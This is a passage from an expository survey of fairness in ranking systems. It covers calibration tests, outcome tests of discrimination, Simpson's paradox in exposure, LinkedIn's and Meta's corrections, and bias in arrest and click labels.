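In every kind of query, an item from group 1 is more likely to be relevant than an item from group 2 with the same score. But suppose that a sixth of group 1's items and three-quarters of group 2's appear in the first kind of query. Both groups then average 40%, and the same shares make every other score calibrated too. Group 1 looks no better than group 2 in the pooled figures because most of group 1's items appear in queries where every item is less relevant than its score suggests. When Korevaar and colleagues simulated this system, raising group 1's scores improved the rankings, but the scores were no longer calibrated.

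### Comparing near ties

Their test, matched pair calibration, looks for this kind of error by comparing items that the ranker considered almost equal. To check whether a ranker undervalues group g, an auditor takes four steps:

1. Collect the scores, groups and outcomes of the items in one list. An outcome could be a click or a rating.
2. Find every pair in which an item from outside g has the same score as an item from g, or beats it by at most a small amount ε.
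3. In each pair, subtract the outcome of the item from outside g from the outcome of the item from g.
4. Average the differences over all the pairs from all the lists.

With M for the set of pairs and y for an outcome, the result is

MPC = (1/|M|) × Σ (y of the item in g − y of the other item)

If the scores are the true probabilities in every list, the expected result lies between −ε and 0, because the item from g scores the same or slightly lower. A clearly positive result means the ranker undervalues g. In the music example with ε = 0.05, the result for new musicians is 50% − 45%, or 5 percentage points. All the pairs come from folk lists, since the scores in pop lists are too far apart.

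A larger ε provides more pairs, but it also includes pairs in which there was good reason to rank one item higher. Korevaar and colleagues advise using the closest pairs, and only as many as the auditor needs for a reliable result. The auditor must also allow for the extra clicks that an item gets from a higher position, for example by using only pairs of neighbours in the list.

A ranker can pass this test and still have the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. In the two-group example, songs with the same score do equally well whichever group they come from, so comparing near ties reveals no error. Yet the feed shows a smaller share of group 2's relevant songs than of group 1's.

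### Becker's test of discrimination

The test applies an idea that the economist Gary Becker introduced in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Comparing a bank's approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit scores can mislead, because the bank may have considered facts the auditor can't see. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that Becker avoided this problem by looking at how often approved loans were repaid. If the bank holds both groups to the same standard, the borrowers who only just qualified should repay equally often in each group. If those from one group repay more often, the bank held them to a higher standard. The test has to use these marginal borrowers because averages over everyone approved are open to the inframarginality objection.

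Economists still use Becker's approach. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applies a profit-based version to an American online lender. If loans to one group are systematically more profitable, the lender probably charged that group too much for its risk.

A ranked list has no single cutoff to show who only just qualified. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, therefore treat every score as a cutoff and compare the outcomes of men and women with similar scores. They tested an old version of People You May Know, the LinkedIn feature that suggests new contacts, and found that women had better outcomes than men with similar scores. Correcting the scores would have moved women up by 0.43 places on average and men down by 0.37.

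This comparison pools all viewers, so it would show no problem in the music example. Korevaar and colleagues instead treat each near tie within a list as a marginal decision. They argue that an error matters to the people behind the items mainly when it loses them a place, and whether it does depends on the other items in the list.

### When a boost is sure to help

Korevaar and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects their measure to the quality of the ranking. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be weights that get smaller down the list, and let the value of a ranking be

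V = Σ wⱼ × (expected outcome of the item in position j)

Suppose we add a small amount α to the score of every item in g. The order within each group stays the same, so the only change is that some items from g overtake items from outside g whose scores were at most α higher. These are exactly the pairs that the test compares. An item from g that overtakes another item gains a larger weight and the other item gets the smaller one, so the value of the ranking changes by

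(larger weight − smaller weight) × (outcome of the item in g − outcome of the other item)

If items from g do better on average in such pairs, each swap has a positive expected value, and so does the whole boost.

This argument depends on two strong assumptions. First, the measure must be positive for every ε up to α, not just the one the auditor chose. Second, the expected difference in outcomes within a pair must depend only on the difference in scores, not on the viewer or the pair's position in the list. Without the second assumption, a ranker could undervalue g near the bottom of lists and overvalue it near the top. The average over all pairs might then be positive even though a boost would have most of its effect near the top, where g is already overvalued.

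The paper's simulation doesn't satisfy the second assumption. When two items from different groups both score 0.4, their relevance differs by 16 percentage points in one kind of query and 8 in the other. The boost still helped because group 1 was underrated in both. The assumptions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. An auditor who finds a positive average should still check where in the lists it comes from.

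### The test on film ratings

Korevaar and colleagues tried their measure on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars. They trained a simple model on the earliest 80% of the ratings and ranked the films in the remaining 20% for each person. They treated each genre as a group and the rating as the outcome. For documentaries, the results were:

| Scores | Matched pair gap | Ranking quality (1 is perfect) |
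|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.278 | 0.9590 |
| Raised for documentaries | 0.006 | 0.9592 |
| Lowered for documentaries | 0.507 | 0.9587 |
| Calibrated by genre | 0.066 | 0.9595 |

People rated documentaries about a quarter of a star higher than other films with equal or slightly higher scores. Calibrating the scores by genre removed about three-quarters of this gap, but the rest was still statistically significant. The gap also shrank but didn't disappear in most other genres, and it grew for musicals and thrillers.

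The team fitted this calibration to the same ratings they used to evaluate it, a setup they call "unrealistic and overfit". A service has to calibrate on past data, so its scores would probably be less accurate than these. The gap that remains even in this setup is therefore stronger evidence that calibration by group isn't enough.

The evidence that closing the gap improves rankings is much weaker. Neither raising nor lowering a genre's scores improved the rankings by a statistically significant amount for any genre. A few changes made the rankings significantly worse, all in the direction that the theorem predicts. For example, rankings got worse when the scores of action films, which the model already overvalued, were raised. The original rankings were close to perfect by this measure, which left little room for improvement.

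### Testing a list without its scores

Outside auditors can rarely see a ranker's scores. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, worked out what an auditor can learn from positions, groups and outcomes alone. A ranker that cares only about outcomes sorts candidates by their expected outcome. Higher candidates should then do at least as well on average as lower ones, whatever the pattern of groups in the list. For any position a above position b,

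E(Y in position a − Y in position b | groups in the list) ≥ 0

If men do better on average than the women ranked directly above them, swapping them would improve the lists, so the ranker must be undervaluing the men.

The condition is only an inequality because the auditor can't tell which decisions were close. A candidate may rank one place above another because of a tiny advantage or a huge one. Small biases can therefore go undetected, although this is less likely in long lists, where adjacent candidates tend to be more alike.

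Roth and colleagues proved that no test using the same data can be stricter. Whenever all the inequalities hold, some set of facts about the candidates would make the ranking optimal. Passing therefore doesn't show that a ranker is fair. The music example passes easily if the auditor pools all the lists, since the average click rate is 62.5% for songs in first place and 40% for those in second. An auditor who knew which lists were for folk listeners would find rates of 45% and 50% on those lists, and the ranker would fail.

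Higher positions also attract more clicks, which makes a biased ranking look better than it is. If moving an item from position b to position a multiplies its clicks by 1 + γ, the auditor should multiply the outcome in position b by the same factor before comparing. Estimating γ takes an experiment that shuffles the order, which usually requires the company's help.

Roth and colleagues checked the test on an old version of InstaJobs, a LinkedIn system that notified people about new jobs. It scored people by how likely they were to apply and to get a recruiter's attention. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the team used these scores to rank up to 11 of the people notified. They then hid the scores and compared people in adjacent places. In all ten comparisons, men had better outcomes than the women ranked one place above them, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The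 team confirmed the result using the scores, finding that men had better outcomes than women with the same score.

The bias in InstaJobs favoured women. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that correcting it would have cut notifications to women by 22% and raised those to men by 17%, while changing the total outcome by less than 1%.

### Lower for every user and higher on average

Measures of exposure can also change when one pools viewers. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, describe a system that ranks relevant items from an Orange group below those from a Blue group for every user. Across all users, however, Orange's relevant items have an average position of 4.3 and Blue's have 4.7, so Orange seems to do better. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. These positions reproduce the averages:

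| | Relevant Blue items | Relevant Orange items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average position | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The system has little data on the casual user and ranks the items relevant to that user near the bottom of their list. Most of Blue's relevant items are in that list, which lowers Blue's average.

Prost and colleagues trace such reversals to two properties of users, performance and competition. Performance is how much more exposure the system gives to a user's relevant items than to the irrelevant ones, and competition is how many relevant items the user has. Suppose one listener likes a single song, which is ranked first, and another likes five songs, which fill the first five places. Both lists are perfect, but the average position of the liked songs is 1 for the first listener and 3 for the second. Musicians whose songs appeal mainly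 to people with broad tastes will therefore seem to rank lower.

They also proved that the pooled gap is a sum over users:

Pooled gap = Σ [c × (gap for the user) + d × n × (performance for the user)]

The weight c is larger for users with many relevant items from both groups. The factor d is the share of one group's relevant items that belong to this user, minus the same share for the other group, and n is the fraction of items that are irrelevant to this user. If each list in the example has eight items, the gaps within lists move Orange down 1.33 places and the differences in performance move it up 1.67, so Orange ends up 0.33 places higher.

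The gap within lists is hard to measure because a service often learns about only one relevant item per user. Prost and colleagues therefore reweight the data so that both groups' relevant items come from similar mixtures of users. In 160 simulations, the pooled estimate of the gap within lists was off by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate by 0.9. On a real recommender, one group's relevant items had less exposure than the other's in the pooled data but more after reweighting. Prost and colleagues don't name the system or publish the size of the gap, and the adjustment depends on which user characteristics they chose to control for.

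The pooled figure can still reflect a real disadvantage. If a musician's fans are mostly casual users who get poor recommendations, the musician loses listeners even if no list favours other musicians. The remedy in that case is to improve recommendations for casual users, whereas fixing a gap within lists means changing how the system ranks musicians against each other. Prost and colleagues count Beutel and colleagues' pairwise accuracy among the pooled measures, so the gap in Google's experiment could partly reflect differences between users.

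### What an auditor needs

An auditor checking whether a ranker is calibrated across groups needs scores and outcomes for the items that compete in the final list, not just for everything the model scored, because earlier stages remove many items. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured this on Microsoft's advertising platform, where the score predicts whether people would judge an advert relevant to a search. The average calibration error was less than 2 percentage points when the model produced the scores, but about 8 points among the adverts that reached the auction. Among adverts with similar scores, the filters between these stages had kept ones that were less relevant than average. Refitting the scores to the remaining adverts cut the error at the auction stage by 60% in one region and 71% in another. The study did not compare demographic groups, but a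 filter that affects two groups differently could leave their scores with different calibration errors.

The auditor should then compare near ties within lists and break the results down by kind of query or viewer, because errors can cancel even across matched pairs. Suppose the established musicians in the pop lists also had a score of 0.45 and a click rate of 45%. New musicians' click rate would be 5 points higher than their rivals' in folk lists and 15 points lower in pop lists. The average difference would be −5 points, the same as if every score were right.

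Exposure should be measured both as a pooled figure and by comparing similar users. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, add that auditors should consider what people were searching for. A high position helps a dentist in a search for good dentists but hurts them in a search for dentists with complaints, so adding up attention across both searches can make a system look fairer than it is.

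Auditors without a company's cooperation may have neither scores nor outcomes. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters and inferred their gender mostly from first names. In the searches where they could see nearly all the candidates, women's share of the first 25 places was almost always lower than their share of the whole list. The difference had almost disappeared by about the 75th place. Women were therefore less visible to recruiters who looked only at the top, but without outcomes we can't tell whether LinkedIn had underrated them.

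## Correcting scores and correcting outcomes

A company that finds its ranker undervalues a group can correct the scores. But the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified remains even when the scores are correct, because one group's relevant items can still get less attention than the other's. One response is for the company to require that the model's scores mean the same thing for every group, and to pursue more equal outcomes through separate decisions about the product.

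### LinkedIn's division of the work

Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, sum up the company's approach in an equation:

AI fairness = equal AI treatment + product equity

Equal AI treatment is a requirement for the model. When a model distributes something scarce, such as places in a list of suggested contacts, LinkedIn protects the people being ranked by requiring that a score mean the same thing in every group, which it calls predictive parity. For the people who see the list, LinkedIn sets a minimum quality that the model's recommendations should reach in every group.

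Product equity covers what LinkedIn does about the inequality that remains when scores are accurate. Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and women are 20% of the people qualified for the job. Accurate scores will not change this imbalance. LinkedIn can tell the recruiter that women are underrepresented and suggest broader search criteria, or hide candidates' names and photos. It can also re-rank the candidates so that the women are not all on the last page.

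LinkedIn separates correcting scores from correcting outcomes partly because the engineers who build a model may not know enough about its effects on people to choose between fairness conditions. Pursuing equal outcomes also requires user research and ongoing oversight. An adjustment inside a model can go unmonitored as the model changes, or no longer comply with the law.

The approach resembles the philosophers' distinction between fair predictions and fair allocations, but it gives one condition priority over the other. By default, every model's scores must mean the same thing for each group, while balance improves only if a product team decides to act. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, balance is therefore the condition that goes unmet.

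Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that this can preserve the status quo and may harm underrepresented groups. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model may give all of them low scores, and a highly qualified member of the group may never appear in anyone's list. LinkedIn calls its policy a "conscious choice" and leaves such cases to product equity, which can include showing some members for whom the model has little data.

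The company's defence, that equal treatment at least stops its algorithms from compounding existing bias, is doubtful for ranked lists. In Singh and Joachims's example of six engineers, sorting by exactly correct scores still turned a small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure.

### The "People Also Viewed" case

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrate their method with People Also Viewed, a ranked list beside a LinkedIn profile that suggests other profiles to visit. The scores underrated women's profiles, which were more likely to lead to a new connection than men's profiles with the same score. LinkedIn measured the gap at 13.3%.

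LinkedIn allows engineers to use gender in a correction only as a last resort, so the team first looked for a cause of the gap. A shortage of data on women did not explain it, since women made up 45% of the recommended members. The team also found no unjustified features in the model. It then trained a small decision tree to sort the cases into eight sets whose errors differed as much as possible. The tree relied heavily on gender, which suggested that a correction might need it too.

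In principle, other features could close the gap. If gender affected the outcome only through how often people click on a profile, a model that knew the click rate would gain nothing from knowing the gender. The team searched LinkedIn's standard member data for such features, tried several ways of choosing among them, and tried to fill in missing data. The table shows the results on past data, using AUC to measure how well the model ranks.

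| Method | Uses gender when scoring | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Fill in missing data with overall averages | No | 13.2% | 64.8% |
| Add many new features | No | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Choose features by causal analysis | No | 11.8% | 65.2% |
| Best other choice of features | No | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| Fill in missing data with averages by gender | Yes | 8.4% | 65.0% |
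| Add gender and many new features | Yes | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Add gender as a feature | Yes | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Calibrate the scores by gender | Yes | 0% | 66.3% |

The best method that did not use gender closed only about a fifth of the gap. Adding many features made the model more accurate, which reduces the total in Elzayn and Goldin's identity, but it left nearly the whole gap, which was the kind of unfairness LinkedIn wanted to fix.

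Calibrating by gender adjusts the finished scores. For each score, the method finds the rate of positive outcomes among the women and among the men who received it, then replaces the score with the rate for the person's gender. Suppose profiles of women who score 0.20 lead to a connection 24% of the time, while men's scores are accurate. A man who scores 0.22 ranks above a woman who scores 0.20, although her profile is more likely to lead to a connection. After the correction, she scores 0.24 and ranks above him. Such changes can explain why the AUC rose as well.

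LinkedIn then tested the corrected scores on live traffic. The gap shrank, and profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, rose by a statistically significant 2%. Women now appeared in more lists, so the team checked whether they were getting more unwanted attention. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%. They reported about 4.6 in every 100,000 connection requests, compared with 4.7 before.

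These figures on women's responses are only a rough guide. The test gave some viewers corrected lists and others the original ones, so the same woman could appear in both. Extra requests from one set of viewers might change how she answered the other. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this interference and treat the comparison as a reasonable heuristic. The rise in profile actions is more trustworthy because it measures what the viewers themselves did.

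The correction helped women because the model had ranked them too low. LinkedIn's old InstaJobs system had ranked women too high, so the same kind of correction would have moved them down. In the two-group example, the scores are already calibrated, so the correction would change nothing and group 2's relevant songs would still reach fewer listeners.

### Re-ranking recruiter searches

LinkedIn had already tried correcting outcomes directly. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company re-ranked the results of LinkedIn Recruiter, its search tool for hiring. If 40% of the candidates who match a search are women, the method is meant to make women about 40% of the first 10 results, the first 25 and so on. Unlike Google's training penalty, it changes the order of the results without changing the model.

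For a group that makes up a share p of the matching candidates, the number in the first k places should be between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. The algorithm fills the places one at a time:

1. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

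Suppose that 40% of the candidates are women and that every man outscores every woman. Men take the first two places. A woman must take the third, because 0.4 × 3 is 1.2, which rounds down to a minimum of one woman. The fourth place goes to a man and the fifth to a woman.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 places, the more underrepresented gender typically received about 99% of its proportional share, up from about 77%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number of positive replies changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users.

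This is good evidence that re-ranking did little harm to recruiters, at least by these measures. It is less clear whether the lists have stayed representative. In their 2025 audit, Behzad and colleagues found that women were underrepresented near the top of most lists. But they had to infer gender, and LinkedIn may count the matching candidates differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

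Geyik and colleagues relate their method to equal opportunity, which requires that qualified men and women have the same chance of appearing near the top. Their method meets this requirement only if everyone who fits the search criteria counts as qualified. Both groups then have a base rate of 100%, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. But the model ranks candidates by their likelihood of being successfully hired, which is a narrower outcome than fitting the criteria, and its rate may differ between men and women.

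If a positive outcome means a successful hire, the method enforces a form of statistical parity but does not preserve equal meaning. The scores do not change, but a place near the top no longer implies the same likelihood of success for men and women. In the two-group example, each group would get 35 places in a 70-place feed. Of the songs shown, 80% of group 1's would be relevant but only 54% of group 2's. The feed would still show similar shares of the two groups' relevant songs, but the method does not guarantee this.

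### Housing advertisements on Meta

Meta changed its outcomes under legal pressure. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's summary of the case, the complaint alleged that the algorithms Meta uses to choose which users see housing adverts relied partly on characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

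The system tries to make the people who see a housing advert resemble the people who could have seen it. An advertiser first chooses an eligible audience, for example everyone near a city. Meta calculates what share of all the adverts shown to that audience in the past 30 days went to each gender and to each of four estimated racial groups. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the times the housing advert appeared:

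Variance = ½ × Σ |share of the eligible audience's adverts − share of this advert|

An impression is one appearance of an advert on someone's screen. If women and men each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but women get 60% of the impressions for a particular advert, the variance is 10%, because that share of the advert's impressions would have to move from women to men to match that split. Among adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required 91.7% to have a variance of at most 10% by gender, and 81% to meet the same limit by estimated race.

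*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta reduces the variance. When a housing advert competes for a place on someone's screen, the system can multiply its bid by a fixed number to make it more or less likely to win. One controller is meant to reduce the variance by gender and another the variance by race. The system raises the bid only if both controllers select an increase, and in one version it otherwise lowers the bid.

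In a two-week test, the version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the number of adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% and 30%, respectively.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender. Since Meta might reject a housing advert that lacked the housing label, they used adverts for things like golf and hair products, and labelled one in each pair as housing to turn the system on. In all 18 race pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5% with the system.

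The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging across the adverts with the system turned on. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. But the comparison does show that the system delivered adverts for very different products to audiences with a similar racial mix.

The more uniform audiences were also 9.8% smaller on average for the same budget, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. For the hair product, which Meta's algorithm would otherwise show mostly to Black women, the system levelled down in four of six comparisons, reaching fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues got better results by dividing the budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and running a separate campaign for each. This usually reached more people in each racial and gender group, at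 a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers could not easily copy this method because the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

The settlement's targets also left large gaps:

- They count impressions, not people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- They count adverts, not audiences. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could exempt most impressions and still meet the target for race.
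- Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that they do not cover combinations of race and gender. An advert that went only to Black men and white women could satisfy both targets without reaching a single Black woman.

Like the recruiter re-ranking, the system equalises exposure. Timmaraju and colleagues say this can be seen as equal opportunity if everyone in the eligible audience counts as qualified, and otherwise as statistical parity. If the people who would click count as positive, the system gives up balance for the positive class. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of men and women, both groups use the site equally, and 1,000 women and 500 men would click. With 1,000 impressions, the target gives 500 to each group. Even if Meta could identify the interested people perfectly, it would reach all of the interested men but only half of the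 interested women. Its click predictions could still be calibrated, because the system changes the bids and not the predictions, but the resulting order no longer means the same thing for both groups.

There is a good case for accepting this drawback in housing advertising. A woman looking for a flat has reason to object if she never sees an advert for one because other women rarely click on such adverts.

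The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then, or how strictly it applies it. Imana and colleagues' results give some reason for concern about voluntary use. Meta had chosen to extend the system to employment and credit adverts, for which it had no binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as housing, about 43% of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system.

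### Whether to use group membership

All three corrections need data on gender or race. Some critics object to using such data, even to make a system fairer, because they think equal treatment means ignoring a person's group. If LinkedIn calibrates by gender, for example, a man and a woman with otherwise identical profiles get different scores.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues reply that the correction is what makes the treatment equal, since without it the man's score is accurate and the woman's is too low. But the women's scores are too low only on average. Suppose that among the women who score 0.20, half have a 30% chance of a positive outcome and half have 18%. The correction raises all of them to 0.24, although the second half were already slightly overrated. Women in that half now rank above a man whose score of 0.22 is accurate. He has a fair complaint, and the best answer is a feature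 that distinguishes the two halves. If nobody can find one, the corrected scores are still closer to the truth overall.

Re-ranking is harder to reconcile with equal treatment in this sense. A candidate can lose a place because of gender even when every score is accurate. LinkedIn rules out affirmative action when it corrects a model and classes the recruiter re-ranking as product equity. Someone could therefore accept calibration by gender and still reject the re-ranking. In defence of re-ranking, everyone in the list meets the recruiter's criteria, and LinkedIn's test found no sign that recruiters were less successful.

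American discrimination law adds to the uncertainty. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the legality of collecting and using group data as ambiguous, even when a company only wants to audit its models. A cautious company might avoid such data altogether. Hellman argues that the law is less restrictive than many developers think.

Meta's case shows that avoiding group data can be risky too, since a company that doesn't measure its outcomes by race cannot tell whether it is discriminating. The settlement required Meta to measure them. But a settlement binds only its parties and does not establish what other companies may do.

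The political climate may make companies even more cautious. In August 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) condemned a federal rollback of special purpose credit programmes, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to set up for disadvantaged groups. These programmes do not involve correcting scores, but a company may see the rollback as a warning about other uses of group data.

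Meta tried to limit its use of group data by withholding each person's gender and race from the controllers. The controllers receive a numerical summary of the person's activity, which Meta produces without using either characteristic, and information about which groups have seen too little of the advert. But the training rewards them for raising bids when this brings the advert to one of those groups. They can learn to do that only if the summary contains information about people's gender and race, so the system still uses group membership by inferring it indirectly.

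Many companies lack demographic data on their users. LinkedIn had more than 630 million members in 2019. Self-ID, a programme it introduced in the United States in 2021 to ask members about their identity, had gathered some information from just over 10 million by 2023. Hsu and colleagues cite a warning that collecting such data can have harmful social effects, even when the purpose is to make a system fairer.

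They suggest treating the use of group data as a matter of degree. A company can use it only to check a finished model, or also to train the model, or also to score each person, and should measure how much fairness each further step adds. Across ten data sets and nearly 400 combinations of models and methods, Hsu and colleagues found that it was hard to make scores mean the same thing for every group without any group data. Methods that used it only in training did considerably better. A company could train such a model on volunteers who had shared their gender or race, then score everyone else without asking for theirs.

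A platform can also estimate the missing data. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. Many of the individual errors may cancel out in an advert's totals, but the totals will be wrong if the estimates are biased. LinkedIn accepts noisy data for measuring a gap between groups but not for correcting it. If the records list some men as women, calibration by gender mistakenly raises those men's scores, and LinkedIn is unwilling to give people scores that it knows will sometimes be wrong.

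## Where the measured base rates come from

A company's records of outcomes can be wrong, just like its demographic data. All the methods described so far compare scores with a recorded outcome, such as an arrest or a click, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat that record as the correct answer. But some people commit crimes without getting arrested, and people click on posts they don't much want to see. A recommender also affects which clicks get recorded, because people can click only on what it shows them.

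### Arrests and offences

Suppose the positives in the two-group example are people whom the police arrest again, and the police catch everyone in group 1 who reoffends but only 64% of those in group 2. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates the number of crimes by dividing arrests by the arrest rate. By this method, group 2's 32 arrests imply 32 / 0.64 = 50 reoffenders, as many as in group 1. The true base rate is therefore 50% in both groups, although the measured rates are 50% and 32%.

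Group 2 therefore has 18 reoffenders with no new arrest. If 2 of them score 0.8 and 16 score 0.2, the results are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2, by arrests | Group 2, by offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Positives among people who score 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Positives among people who score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 64% |

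The scores are calibrated for arrests but underestimate group 2's rate of reoffending. The true base rates are equal, so the theorem allows a score to meet all three conditions, but these scores meet none for offences. The gaps in error rates are also wider than they appear in the arrest records. Depending on which scores the 18 people received, the tool misses 60% to 68% of group 2's reoffenders.

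Equalising error rates on the same arrest records would not solve the problem. Suppose a new tool flags 80% of the people with a new arrest and 20% of everyone else, in both groups. If it also flags 20% of the 18 reoffenders in group 2 who were not rearrested, it misses about 42% of group 2's reoffenders and 20% of group 1's.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how unrecorded offences could affect COMPAS's error rates. They supposed that the records contain every reoffence by Black defendants but miss enough by white defendants to make the true base rates equal. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives white defendants a false positive rate between 5% and 29% and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%. The corresponding rates for Black defendants are 45% and 28%. The gaps in both error rates would therefore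 remain even if the two groups reoffended equally often.

They also found that the evidence for COMPAS's calibration is fragile. If 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without an arrest, COMPAS would fail a standard test of calibration across races. A tool built on Pennsylvania data seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but this apparent bias could disappear if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

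The direction of the bias in arrest records depends on the crime. For drug offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied incidents known to the police in 16 states in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders, but arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black. A single correction for race would therefore be wrong for many crimes.

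Biased records also complicate the advice to make scores more accurate. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. The other has probably committed more crimes, but the one in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) recommends leaving out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the record and the true outcome in opposite directions.

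False labels can make a model look fair. In tests on fraud detection, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that models tended to have equal error rates when false labels made fraud appear equally common in both groups.

### Clicks and wants

Kleinberg and colleagues' advert example concerns women who want to see an advert, but a platform mostly records who clicks. Suppose someone wants to see 10% of the posts by friends of their own race and 10% of the posts by other friends. If they click on 80% of the wanted posts in the first set and 50% in the second, the click rates are 8% and 5%. Scores of 8% and 5% are calibrated for clicks, but they rank the first set higher even though the person wants to see the same share of each. Measuring balance on clicks also leaves out the wanted posts that the person scrolled past.

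Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for this pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 American users to share their screens, go through the first 60 posts in their feeds, and rate from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Interviewers noted the apparent race of each author. Users said they wanted posts by people of their own race and posts by others about equally, but Facebook ranked own-race posts 1.19 places higher than posts by others with the same rating. In India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

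Agan and colleagues attribute the gap to quick, unthinking clicks, which tend to be more prejudiced than considered choices. In their laboratory experiment, people had a stronger preference for films recommended by their own group when they had to choose in a hurry, and an algorithm trained on those hurried choices was more biased. They found no detectable gap in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two systems differ in other ways and users rated how familiar the suggested people were rather than how much they wanted to befriend them.

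Collecting more clicks would not correct for the difference between what users click and what they want, because it would only measure clicks more precisely. A platform could instead survey some users, predict where clicks depart from what people say they want, and adjust the ranking. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which studied young American adults, finds that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But survey answers may also differ from what people want.

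### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a recommender has no data on whether someone would have clicked on an item it didn't show. The music service in the earlier example showed only songs with a score of 10%, so it had click records only for those songs. People clicked on 10% of them whether the musician was new or established. In those records, the scores looked calibrated and the base rates looked equal, but the true base rates were 1.9% for new musicians and 3.7% for established ones.

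*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that fairness among accepted cases does not guarantee fairness overall. A lender that checks for equal opportunity only among approved applicants will always find no gap between groups, because every creditworthy person among them got a loan.

A service can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in these predictions distort the base rates. It follows from the analysis by Valdrighi and colleagues that in each group

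estimated base rate = true base rate + r × e

where r is the share of cases with no observed outcome and e is the average amount by which the predictions for those cases are too high. Suppose the true base rate is 10% for both new and established musicians. If the service shows 20% of the new musicians' songs and its predictions for the rest are 5 percentage points too low, it will estimate their base rate at 10% − 0.8 × 5% = 6%. If its predictions for established musicians are right, it will find a gap of 4 points that does not exist.

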